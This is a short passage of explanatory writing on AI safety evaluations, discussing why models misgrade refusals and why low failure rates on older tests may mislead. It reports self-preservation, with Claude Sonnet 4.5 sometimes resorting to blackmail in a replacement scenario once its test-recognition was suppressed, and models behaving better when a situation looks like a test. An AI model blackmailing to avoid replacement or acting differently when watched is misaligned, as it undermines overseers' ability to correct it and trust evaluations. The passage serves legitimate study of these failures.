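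This looks like a principle applied too broadly. A model that has learned to oppose mass surveillance may apply that principle when grading a refusal, where honesty should have come first. Similarity to familiar harmful requests might have the same result. Models from other companies also showed some of these failures, so the failures can't be attributed to training on reasons. Lynch and colleagues looked for scenarios that produced failures and adapted many of them to particular models, so the frequencies are weak evidence of how often models fail in ordinary use.

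Their report also gives a reason to be cautious about the low rates on the older tests. When researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognizing a test, it sometimes resorted to blackmail in the original scenario, which it otherwise never did. A model can therefore pass partly because the situation looks like a test, and a real company replacing its email agent may not look like one.
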